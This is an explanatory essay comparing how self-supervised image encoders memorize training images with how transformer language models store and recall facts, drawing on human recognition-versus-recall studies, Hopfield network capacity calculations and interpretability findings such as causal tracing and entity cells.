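# Recognition and Cued Recall: Comparing Image Encoders' Memory for Training Images with Language Models' Memory for Facts

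## What is being compared, and what is the objection?

Psychologists separately test recognition, in which a person is given an item and has to tell whether it is old or new, and recall, in which the person has to produce an item that is absent. Both have rough equivalents in artificial neural networks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a word that is not in the prompt. An image encoder, which is a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, can respond differently to a picture from its training data than to a new one, but it cannot state anything about the picture. Researchers call both memory, and some have drawn a parallel between them. The dispute is over whether the parallel holds despite the difference between recognition and recall.

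An old photograph of a former colleague can prompt both recognition and cued recall. Judging whether you have met the person is recognition, which means telling a stored item from a new one when the item itself is present. Remembering the person's name is cued recall, which means producing stored content in response to a cue that is associated with it but doesn't contain it. Here the face is the cue and the name is the content. Lancaster University's glossary gives nearly the same example, with a picture of a long-lost friend as the cue to the friend's name. Free recall has no such cue, as when somebody tries to list everyone who worked in the old office.

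Many people who recognize a face but can't recall the name conclude that they are bad with names. The University of York (2018) called that conclusion misleading when it announced a study of the effect, because it compares recognition of faces with recall of names, and people are much better at recognition in general. When the researchers tested recognition of both, people did better with unfamiliar names than with unfamiliar faces. So a gap between two memories can come from a difference in how they were tested. People can also recognize a face by familiarity alone, which is a single signal of how strongly the face matches something stored and carries no other details. The objection to the parallel between images and facts relies on that possibility.

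### Image encoders

A pure image encoder takes an image and returns a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector called the image's embedding. The encoder has no text input, text output or image generator.

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without labels. A common method starts by making views of each training image, which are randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured or masked versions of it. The training program passes two views of one image, x′ and x″, through the encoder f, measures the distance between f(x′) and f(x″), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An encoder could minimize this distance by giving every image the same vector, which would be useless, so each method adds a way to prevent that. SimCLR, a well-known method, pushes the embeddings of different images apart. Training also has a side effect that matters for memory, because if one crop of a photograph shows only water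 and another shows a swan, it pulls their embeddings together even though nothing in the water depicts a swan.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large encoder of this kind from Meta. The encoder has 6.7 billion weights in 40 layers and returns 4,096 numbers for the whole image and another 4,096 for each small patch. Each training image goes in as ten crops, two large and eight small. The largest curated part of the training data holds about 1.7 billion images, which the team selected from some 17 billion public Instagram pictures.

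Most of these methods compute the training loss on the output of a small extra network, the projector, which sits on top of the main network, the backbone. After training, users normally discard the projector and use the backbone's output. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found that this can add around 30 percentage points of classification accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They attribute the gain to a mismatch between the training task and the later one. Training makes the projector's output insensitive to whatever differs between views, such as colour, but a later task may need that information, which the backbone still holds. An encoder in training thus produces two embeddings per image, and anyone making a claim about its memory ought to say which one they mean.

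The encoder has no way to take or answer questions, and none of the 4,096 numbers stands for a word or for "seen before". Strictly speaking, researchers have to infer even the recognition. Instance memorization is a change in an encoder's behaviour on one image that depends on that image having been in the training set. Researchers can detect it only by comparing vectors, usually against a reference model that had the same training without the image.

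### Language models

A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the parts of the usual design, the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: at a given token, it weighs that token and the earlier ones and gathers information from them in proportion. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward or fully-connected layer) works on each position by itself. Both add their output to what is already there, so at every position and in every layer

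new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The comparison with images depends largely on the MLP. In simplified form, its output is a weighted sum, g(x·k₁)v₁ + g(x·k₂)v₂ + …, where x is the incoming vector, each k and v is a learned vector, and g is a simple nonlinear function. When a k matches x well, its paired v gets a large weight. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted this literally as a memory with keys and values. They found that the keys correlate with patterns in the training text and that the values, especially in the upper layers, favour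 the tokens likely to come right after those patterns.

In this research, "fact" means only a triple of subject, relation and object held in the model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which a GPT model continues with "Seattle". The prompt contains the subject and the relation but not the object, so the model presumably retrieves the object from its weights, which is cued recall by the psychologist's definition.

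Many image encoders are transformers too. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. For *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024), where SSL stands for self-supervised learning, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues trained a small vision transformer that divides a 32-by-32-pixel image into 64 patches, represents each as a vector of 192 numbers, and adds one more vector for the whole image. Attention and MLP sublayers then process these vectors. The two kinds of network differ most in their inputs and outputs. A language model takes in discrete tokens and outputs probabilities over a vocabulary, while a vision transformer trained purely as an encoder takes in continuous pixel values and outputs vectors.

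### Reading a vector from outside

To get an answer from an embedding vector, researchers have to add a readout, and two are standard. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings of labelled images. It computes a score b + w·x for each category, where x is the image's embedding and b and w are learned separately for each category, and predicts the category with the highest score. A nearest-neighbour search requires no training. It finds the few embeddings in a labelled collection that are closest to the new image's embedding and predicts the most common label among them.

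Nearest-neighbour classification and linear probing are still the standard tests for self-supervised encoders. *CODI* (2026), which presents a newer training method for vision transformers, uses both on ImageNet. The two tests tend to give similar results. In a shortened training run, Siméoni and colleagues got 84.6 percent on ImageNet with nearest neighbours and 87.2 percent with a linear probe.

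Probes also work on language models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes on attention outputs from just before a model names the object of a fact, to identify which of five relations the fact expressed. With five examples of each relation, accuracy reached 91 percent. They caution that tracing a probe's decision back through its inputs explains the probe, not the language model's own computation.

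The caution applies more strongly to encoders, because a readout adds information of its own. A probe that outputs "swan" got the label from its training examples, and a neighbour search gets it from the neighbours. The encoder contributes only the vector's position. A language model's output layer, by contrast, is trained with the rest of the model. People can reasonably disagree about whether the probe only translates what the vector already holds or may be supplying the answer.

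### The comparison

The claim that memorized images are the visual counterpart of stored facts is stronger than any claim in the two works that most directly suggest it. Wang and colleagues studied where encoders memorize individual training images. In vision transformers, they found more memorization in the MLP sublayers than in attention, and they describe this as "the same trend" that earlier work had reported for language transformers. They assert a similarity only in location. They also warn that findings do not carry over easily from language to vision, since language models work on discrete, interpretable tokens and vision transformers work on continuous patches.

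Their glossary goes beyond location, though, and defines memorization as what happens when a model "stores detailed information on its training data". At the level of layers, they measure how much closer together an encoder places the views of an image because it was trained on that image. The dispute is almost entirely about whether this closeness amounts to detailed information.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) also applies the vocabulary used for language models to vision, interpreting both the MLP and the attention layers of vision transformers as key-value memories. But the networks in that study were trained to classify images, so unlike a pure encoder, they have an output for each category.

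The other source of the comparison concerns cueing. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) gave an encoder a background crop from a training image and tried to identify what had been in the foreground. They liken this to prompting a language model with the start of a string from its training data and getting the rest, which in some earlier studies included home addresses. They acknowledge that their encoder "is not generative", which they say makes extraction significantly harder. It also has no decoder, so they had to interpret its vectors using nearest-neighbour search and a separately trained image generator. Their analogy is also to memorized strings, and reproducing a home address after the exact text that preceded it in training differs from giving the location of the Space Needle, which a model can usually do under many phrasings.

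A fair version of the view is that training can leave information specific to one image in an encoder's weights, much as it leaves information specific to one subject in a language model's weights. On this view, both may be stored largely in the same kind of sublayer in transformers, and in both cases part of the original may be enough to recover the rest.

### The objection

Against this stands a short argument.

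1. Researchers credit a language model with a fact because it passes a test of cued recall. Given the subject and the relation, it produces the object.
2. A pure image encoder passes only a test of recognition. Given a training image, it returns a vector from which one can tell that the image is old.
3. Success at recognition does not show that the attributes of an item are in store, because a signal of familiarity would be enough.
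4. So memorized images are not the counterpart of stored facts.

Step 1 treats cued recall as the test of whether a model has a fact. That is plausible for the Space Needle prompt, but it depends on how a language model gets from a subject and a relation to an attribute, particularly whether it retrieves something stored. It also depends on whether language models can recognize facts they cannot recall. If a model reliably picks out a true statement that it fails to produce, then recall is too strict a test even for language models.

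Step 2 is an empirical claim with two parts. The first is that encoders recognize training images at all. Testing this requires a way to tell whether an encoder has stored a particular image, rather than only learned what pictures of that sort look like. The second is that encoders only recognize, which means they cannot supply the missing part of a stored image when given another part as a cue. The background crops of Meehan and colleagues are the obvious test case for this second part. The difficulty is ruling out correlation, the inference of a missing part from regularities across many images, as when water suggests some kind of waterbird.

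The claim in step 3 is about whether recognizing an item takes less stored information than recalling it, in people as well as machines. Someone who can pick one face out of thousands must have stored something about that face, but it is less clear whether they stored any of its attributes or only enough to tell faces they have seen from new ones.

Step 4 follows only if the absence of recall reflects what the encoder has stored. Recall might instead be missing because the model is visual, or because it has no decoder. The conclusion also depends on a fact being the right comparison for a memorized image, when a memorized passage of text may be a closer match.

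The outcome affects which interpretability methods suit each kind of memory. To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues corrupt the subject in the prompt, restore individual internal states, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. A pure image encoder assigns no probability to any answer, so the same procedure won't work until someone adds a readout or picks another quantity to measure.

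## Does recognizing an item take less stored information than recalling it?

According to step 3 of the objection, recognizing an item does not show that its attributes are stored. The example of the familiar face without a name does not establish this, because it shows only what a person could retrieve on one occasion, not what their memory contains. Psychologists have investigated the question with experiments in which people study lists of pictures or words. Modellers have used networks so simple that one can calculate how much information their connections store.

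### Two accounts of recognition and recall

The two-stage account, or generation-recognition theory, treats recognition as a part of recall. To recall a word from a list, a person first searches memory for candidates and then checks whether each one was on the list. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies the candidate, so only the check remains. This would explain why people usually do better at recognition, because recall has an extra stage at which it can fail. It also implies that anyone who can recall a word should be able to recognize it. If the account is right, step 3 looks safe, because a memory could be good enough for the check but not for the search.

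In the dual-process account, a person may recognize something through familiarity or through recollection, which brings back details of the earlier encounter, such as where it took place. Recollection has a lot in common with recall.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity is faster than recollection. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (Cortes, Greve and colleagues, 2007) cites recordings of brain activity in which a signal linked to familiarity appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus, and one linked to recollection appears at 500 to 800 milliseconds. People who have to answer very quickly also rely mostly on familiarity. Other evidence suggests that the two processes depend on different parts of the brain. *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier, 2001) describes a small region of the temporal lobe where, in monkeys,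 about a quarter of the neurons respond strongly to a new object and only weakly or briefly when it appears again. Cortes and colleagues caution that it is still unclear which brain area is linked to each process, and that the link seems to depend on the kind of stimulus.

Step 3 doesn't need the anatomy to be right. It needs only the possibility of familiarity without recollection.

### Ten thousand pictures

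Standing's *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973) is the best-known demonstration of how much people can recognize. Five students looked at 10,000 photographs, 2,000 a day, for five seconds each. They then saw 160 pairs, each with one old picture and one new one, and wrote down which looked more familiar. On average they made 27.2 errors, so they were right 83 percent of the time.

Some of the right answers were lucky. Someone who remembers nothing about a pair guesses correctly half the time, so each error implies roughly one lucky guess. With S pictures studied, T test trials and E errors, Standing therefore estimated the number of pictures retained as

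S × (T − 2E) / T = 10,000 × (160 − 54.4) / 160 = 6,600.

Students who studied 1,000 pictures retained about 770 by the same formula, and those who studied 4,000 retained about 2,490. The number retained kept rising with the number shown, and Standing called the capacity of recognition memory for pictures "almost limitless".

The students may have needed to store only a very rough impression of each picture, because the new pictures came at random from the same varied collection. Standing also had four other students pick out one old picture from a sequence of up to 32. After a correction for guessing, they did about as well as with a sequence of two. The signal separating old pictures from new must therefore have been fairly sharp, but it could still have been a single number per picture. Recognition is hard when the items are similar. Standing knew of only one clear case of truly poor picture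 memory in the literature, and it came from a study that used items chosen to be easy to confuse.

Standing also compared recognition with recall directly. Ten students saw 200 pictures, spent 40 minutes writing descriptions of as many as they could remember, and then took a recognition test. Standing estimated that they had retained 175 pictures for recognition but recalled only 51.6. The ratio between the two scores was higher for printed words, at 5.5 (134.5 against 24.5), than for pictures, at 3.4, so pictures aren't unusually well suited to recognition tests. The descriptions were short but specific, such as "Two boys and man in field with oxen". The score of 51.6 already allows for lucky matches. Standing had raters compare the descriptions with 200 pictures that the students had never seen, and about 13 percent fitted one well enough to count as good.

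People had certainly stored attributes for about a quarter of the pictures. The experiment can't show whether they had also stored attributes for the other 120 or so that they recognized, or had only familiarity, because the free recall test gave no cue for any particular picture. Someone who failed to write down the oxen might have remembered them if asked about a field.

### Words that people can recall but not recognize

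Taken strictly, the two-stage account implies that nobody can fail to recognize a word they can recall. Tulving reported a counterexample in *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968). Sixteen people studied 48 pairs of words until they had got through the whole list twice without a mistake. They then took a recognition test on the second word of each pair and missed about 10 percent of them.

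Tulving and Thomson produced a much larger effect in 1973. Participants studied 24 target words, each next to a weakly related cue, such as "ground" for COLD. They then saw strong associates of the targets, such as "hot", and wrote down the words that came to mind, which included many of the targets. When asked to mark which of these words had been on the study list, they picked out only about 24 percent of the targets they had written. They then recalled about 63 percent of the targets when given the original weak cues. In item-by-item results from this kind of experiment, nobody recognized COLD, LIGHT or WATER, though between 13 and 21 people had written down each one.

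This result is hard to reconcile with the simple two-stage account. The participant had already found the right word and written it down, so the search had succeeded, but the check failed. Yet the participant recalled the same word soon afterwards when given a different cue.

Tulving and Thomson's explanation was encoding specificity, the principle that a cue works to the extent that it matches how the person encoded the item during study. How strongly the cue and item are associated in general matters much less. Ozubko (2021) illustrates the principle with the word GENERAL. Someone who studied it in the context of "military" may have pictured an army officer, and may then fail to recognize the word next to "specific", where it means something else. Thomson and Tulving had already tested the idea in 1970. According to their abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, weak cues that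 had been present during study greatly improved recall compared with having no cue. On this view, a recognition test is also a cued test, and its cue is a copy of the target, which isn't always the best cue.

Later work found a regular relationship between the two tests. If r is the overall proportion of words that people recognize, the Tulving–Wiseman function puts the proportion recognized among the words they can recall at roughly

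r + ½(r − r²).

With r at 60 percent, this gives 72 percent, compared with 100 percent under the simple two-stage account and 60 percent if the tests were completely independent.

One other explanation for at least part of the effect is that people behave oddly when asked to recognize words they have just produced. The Psychonomic Society's *Fickle memory! Why can I recall a thing but not recognize it?* describes the worry that participants may produce too many words because they know they can reject some later, and then reject some because they feel obliged to. This could apply to Tulving and Thomson's procedure, but it fits the 1968 experiment less well, because those participants had learned the pairs perfectly and did not generate the test words.

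A defender of the two-stage account can also argue that COLD as a property of the ground and COLD as the opposite of hot are two different items, and that people correctly rejected the one they had not studied. Experiments with famous names give this some support. Many people don't recognize "Cooper" as a famous author's name but can supply it when asked for the author whose first names are James Fenimore. But with unique surnames such as Kierkegaard, people failed to recognize only 1.4 percent of the names they could recall. So a revised version of the account may hold for items with a single meaning.

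Even so, Roediger, Schacter and Craik (2026), in *Endel Tulving*, still count recognition failure among Tulving's main contributions, along with the distinction between memories that are available (stored) and those that are accessible (retrieved by the present cue). This distinction limits how far psychology supports the objection. Familiarity may be enough for recognition, so success at recognition doesn't show that attributes are available. But failure at recall shows only that they were not accessible with that cue. Likewise, a language model's failure to complete one prompt may show only that the prompt did not retrieve the fact.

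### One network that can do both

With people, nobody can look inside and count what is available. With a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory from 1982, it is possible to do the sums. The network has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. A memory is a pattern of N values, so it holds N bits if the values are random. To store P patterns, the network sets the weight between units i and j to

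wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ sᵢᵖ sⱼᵖ,

where sᵢᵖ is the value of unit i in pattern p (the p is a label, not a power) and the sum runs over all P patterns. No unit has a connection to itself. A weight thus goes up for each pattern in which the two units agree and down for each in which they differ.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged or incomplete version of it and repeatedly updates its units. Unit i adds up wᵢⱼxⱼ over the other units, where xⱼ is the current value of unit j, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. When recall succeeds, the units settle into the stored pattern.

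For recognition, one sets the units to the pattern in question, leaves them alone and calculates a single number, the energy:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ.

In a network with four units and one stored pattern, (+1, +1, −1, −1), the stored pattern has an energy of −1.5. An unrelated pattern, (+1, −1, +1, −1), has an energy of +0.5, so low energy indicates familiarity. The same weights also support recall. If the network starts with the stored pattern but the last unit wrongly set to +1, the other three units give it an input of −0.75, which flips it to −1.

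Bogacz and colleagues point out that the network does not compute its own energy. Something outside the network has to set its units and calculate the energy, so even this familiarity signal depends on a readout.

The weights have very different limits for recognition and recall. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) gives the classic result that a network of N units can recall about 0.138N patterns, with fewer than 1.5 percent of the retrieved values wrong. Beyond that, the patterns interfere with each other too much for the units to settle into the right one.

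For familiarity, Bogacz and colleagues derive the limit by separating signal from noise. When the units hold a stored pattern, that pattern's own contribution to 2E is about −N. The other patterns add noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(2P). A new pattern produces only the noise. The natural threshold is halfway between the two averages, at −N/2, and a judgment goes wrong when the noise is large enough to cross it. For a normal distribution, errors stay at 1 percent if the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations away from each average, so

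N/2 = 2.33 × √(2P), which gives P ≈ 0.023N².

Bogacz and Brown (2003), in *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, give the same constant, 0.023 patterns per modifiable connection, for a related network. They explain intuitively that recall has to produce the values of N units while a familiarity judgment has only one output, so judging familiarity is about N times easier.

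### A network of 1,000 units

A network with N = 1,000 has about a million connections, counting each pair in both directions. It can recall 0.138 × 1,000 = 138 patterns and recognize 0.023 × 1,000,000 = 23,000, about 167 times as many.

The 138 recalled patterns have 1,000 bits each, or 138,000 bits altogether. Tyulmankov and others count one bit per recognized pattern, for "old" or "new", so 23,000 familiar patterns come to 23,000 bits. By this count, recognizing 23,000 patterns takes a sixth as much total information as recalling 138.

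The recognition total, however, counts only the one-bit answer for each pattern, and answering reliably takes more than one bit of storage. To tell the members of a set from random outsiders with a false-alarm rate of ε, a memory needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per member. At 1 percent that is between six and seven bits, which would bring the total for 23,000 patterns to around 150,000 bits. The recall total, on the other hand, includes information already in the cue. Tyulmankov explains that a network can hold fewer patterns when it has to fill in more of each one, and close to the limit the cue must already resemble the stored pattern. So the totals don't clearly favour either kind of memory. The difference per item is much more certain, because a handful of bits is enough to recognize a pattern that would take 1,000 bits to write out.

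A network holding 23,000 patterns is far past its limit for recall. Bogacz and colleagues note that a network can still detect familiar patterns when its weights store too many for it to retrieve any. Step 3 needs such a memory, one that recognizes its items with 99 percent accuracy but can't recall any of them.

Some information about the attributes remains, though. Suppose someone knows 999 values of a stored pattern and wants the last one. The input to the missing unit is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of √(P/N). With 138 stored patterns, the noise is about 0.37, and the input has the right sign more than 99 percent of the time. With 23,000 patterns, the noise is about 4.8, and the sign is right only 58 percent of the time. The energy is still reliable with that many patterns only because it adds up a thousand of these weak signals.

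Recognition is also right only 58 percent of the time when the choice is between a stored pattern and a copy with one value changed, because picking the version with the lower energy gives the same answer as the sign of the missing unit's input. A memory can be almost perfect at telling stored patterns from random ones and still be nearly useless when the alternatives are close. People similarly do well with varied photographs and poorly with confusable ones.

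Bogacz and colleagues also estimated that the human perirhinal cortex, if it worked like their model, could tell old from new for about 100 million patterns, with one error in a million. By a similar calculation, the part of the hippocampus that researchers often model as a recall network could recall only about 100,000 patterns. Bogacz and Brown equate 100 million patterns to seeing a new picture every 30 seconds for a hundred years.

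### How far the numbers carry over

All these limits grow with N², but the constants depend on how many errors one accepts. Cortes and colleagues put the familiarity limit at N²/2, or 500,000 patterns for 1,000 units, because they set it where the signal equals the standard deviation of the noise. With a threshold halfway between old and new, about 31 percent of judgments would be wrong at that point. Bogacz and colleagues also built a version of their network without feedback connections. With 1,000 units, it can tell old from new for 12,000 patterns (0.012N²) with 1 percent errors, but only about 3,000 (0.003N²) with one error in a million.

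They also assume random patterns with no correlation between units, which is a serious restriction for photographs. In simulations with 200 neurons, Bogacz and Brown found that an average correlation of just 0.04 between inputs cut the capacity of the standard learning rule to less than a fifth. A rule that instead weakens connections between active units kept almost 90 percent of its capacity, because it ignores what the patterns share and stores what is distinctive about each. Correlation also reduces the capacity for recall. Tyulmankov notes that a standard Hopfield network can hold only a fixed number of correlated patterns, however many units it has.

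Correlations among stored items can even make an item that was never stored seem familiar. Bogacz and colleagues gave a network 15 patterns that each overlapped with a pattern A, but did not give it A itself. The network then classified A as familiar in 62.4 percent of 1,000 runs. People make similar mistakes when they study "sugar", "sour" and "taste" and later claim to have seen "sweet". A familiarity signal on its own may therefore mean only that an item is typical of what was stored.

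The 0.138N limit depends on the learning rule and the network's architecture. Tyulmankov lists other learning rules that allow N or even 2N patterns, and modern Hopfield networks, which have an extra hidden layer, can recall a number of patterns that grows as a power of N or exponentially. They need extra units to do this, since the size of the hidden layer still limits what they can store.

A trained image encoder does not closely resemble any of these networks. It has many layers, it is trained on strongly correlated images, often many times, and training gradually adjusts its weights to bring views of the same image together. The formulas therefore don't give its capacity for either kind of memory. But they show that a network can recognize items accurately even when their attributes are almost impossible to retrieve from the same weights, so recognition alone is weak evidence that a network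 has stored an item's attributes. A better test would use alternatives that differ only in the attribute at issue, such as a photograph of a swan and the same photograph with a goose in its place.

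## How does a language model produce an attribute from a subject and a relation?

A language model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" in one pass through its layers. Nobody designed the steps it uses, whereas the designer of a Hopfield network chooses the rules by which it stores and recalls patterns. Training only adjusted the language model's weights to predict the next token. Researchers have worked out part of the mechanism by interfering with models as they run. Step 1 of the objection, which treats a correct completion as cued recall, depends on what they found.

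### One prompt, layer by layer

The standard account comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a GPT model continues with "Apple".

"Beats" and "Music" are separate tokens, and neither identifies the company alone. Since attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones, "Music" is the first position where the whole name is available. Attention in the early layers copies information about "Beats" to that position, and the vector there comes to represent the company rather than the word "Music".

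MLP sublayers in the early and middle layers then add attributes of the company to that vector. They add many attributes at once, not just the owner, because "is owned by" comes later in the text and can't affect the vector at this position. One can see which ones by multiplying the vector by the model's output matrix, as if the last layer had produced it, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. For the subject "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

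Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation to the final position, "by". An attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own parameters. In the later layers, some heads at "by" give a large weight to the vector at "Music" and copy part of it to "by". The part they copy depends on the information about the relation already at "by". If this succeeds, "Apple" gets the highest score in the output layer.

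*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar arrangement in two sizes of Gemma 2, a newer model from Google. Early attention heads merged the subject's name into its last token, and later heads moved attributes from there to the end of the prompt.

### MLPs as memories with keys and values

Attributes appear in the step that most resembles a lookup. An MLP's output is the sum of its values v, each weighted by g(x·k), where x is the incoming vector and k is the key paired with v. A common choice for g is g(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

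Suppose an MLP has two pairs. The keys respond to two of the numbers in x, which represent the subject's name: k₁ = (1, 0) responds to the Space Needle and k₂ = (0, 1) to the Eiffel Tower. Each value is a sum of two attribute vectors, v₁ = Seattle + 1962 and v₂ = Paris + 1889, where the years are those in which the towers opened. If the name is "Space Needle", x might be (0.9, −0.2). The first match is 0.9 and the second is −0.2, which g turns into zero. The output is therefore

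0.9 × v₁ + 0 × v₂ = 0.9 × Seattle + 0.9 × 1962.

The vector now contains both attributes of the Space Needle and neither attribute of the Eiffel Tower. A later attention head can copy the city if the prompt continues "is located in the city of", or the year if it continues "opened in the year".

In a real layer, the output is usually a blend of values, so the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle need not have a key-value pair to itself. In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues examined a model with 16 layers and 4,096 pairs in each. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Some were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", and others were topics, such as television shows. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the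 pairs in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not ranked highest by any single value.

Meng and colleagues use a different version of the idea that allows for this. They treat the whole pattern of activity across the pairs, g(x·k₁), g(x·k₂) and so on, as one long key, and the layer's second weight matrix W as a device that turns each such key into the right value. If the long keys are at right angles to each other and have length 1, a suitable matrix is

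W = Σ v kᵀ,

which multiplies every number in a value by every number in its key and adds up the results over all stored facts. This is close to the Hopfield rule, except that the Hopfield network associates each pattern with itself, while W associates a key with something different. The association also has a direction, because W turns keys into values and not the reverse. Meng and colleagues found that they had to edit "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

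### Causal tracing

An MLP's formula allows it to store facts, but the first strong evidence that it does so came from activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. In Meng and colleagues' version, causal tracing, the model is run three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

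1. In the clean run, they let the model process the prompt normally and record all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one clean vector, at one token and in one layer. The later computations then proceed without further interference.

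A vector's effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring a single clean vector recovers the answer while the subject's name is still corrupted, that vector must carry information about the answer or the subject.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. The effect in the middle of the network, several words before the answer, was new.

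They then restored the outputs of the two kinds of sublayer separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored individual vectors while holding the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors in low layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. So the low-layer vectors matter mainly because of what the MLPs above them add. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study of a two-layer toy model, is consistent with this, since causal tracing gave the first MLP a larger role than the second.

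However, causal tracing locates activations, while facts are supposed to be stored in the weights. An MLP whose output restores the prediction "Seattle" may store the city, or it may produce a clearer representation of the Space Needle from which a later component retrieves the city. Meng and colleagues tried to settle this by editing MLP weights, but researchers dispute whether a fact's location predicts the best place to edit it.

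### Following the information between tokens

Geva, Bastings and colleagues tested when information reaches the final position. They ran about 1,200 prompts through each of GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion weights), and blocked attention from the final position to chosen tokens over a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. The relation thus reaches the final position before the attribute does, regardless of the order of subject and relation in the prompt.

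Geva and colleagues measured how many attributes the subject's vector contains by taking its 50 highest-scoring tokens and calculating the share that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. It was only 4 percent for the average of the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2, so most of the attributes come from later processing. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced the share by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention sublayers. The measure is crude, since a word can appear in an article without being an attribute of its subject, but the difference between the two kinds of sublayer is large.

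The last step, extracting the answer, happens mostly in attention. For 68 percent of prompts, at least one attention sublayer's update to the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31 percent for MLP sublayers. When attention extracted the answer, that token had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000, so the heads do more than pass on the most prominent attribute.

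Some heads may even hold part of the fact. In 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of some head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. About 150 heads in GPT-2 had such mappings, and those with the most had hundreds. This differs from the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues that the middle MLPs store the facts and attention only copies them.

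### Entity cells

If early MLPs add the attributes, single key-value pairs in them may each respond to one subject. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pair an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron in the brain that responds only to one's grandmother.

They searched for these cells in seven models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities. The prompts vary the attribute but keep the name, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, the researchers recorded how active every MLP neuron was (a neuron here is one key with its value) and expressed this as z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They ranked the neurons by

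S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36. One with the same mean but a standard deviation of 4 scores only 9, because its activity depends too much on which attribute the prompt mentions. The top neuron is the candidate cell for that entity.

The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, but 99 percent of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The neuron for Barack Obama is in layer 2. Most misspellings and variants of his name led to the same neuron, and "Paris" led to the same neuron in several scripts, so these neurons do not simply detect a string of letters. However, in the published list, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end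 in the same word, which suggests that some neurons respond to a word more than to an entity.

The researchers suppressed a cell by multiplying its activity by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially damaged recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model in general.

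In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave that token an average vector for entities in general, and then activated one cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, activating that entity's cell put a correct answer among the five most probable tokens 63 percent of the time. Activating another entity's cell did so 2 percent of the time, no better than the average vector alone. Activating more cells hardly helped, since one cell was enough for 41 of 79 entities and several were enough for 42.

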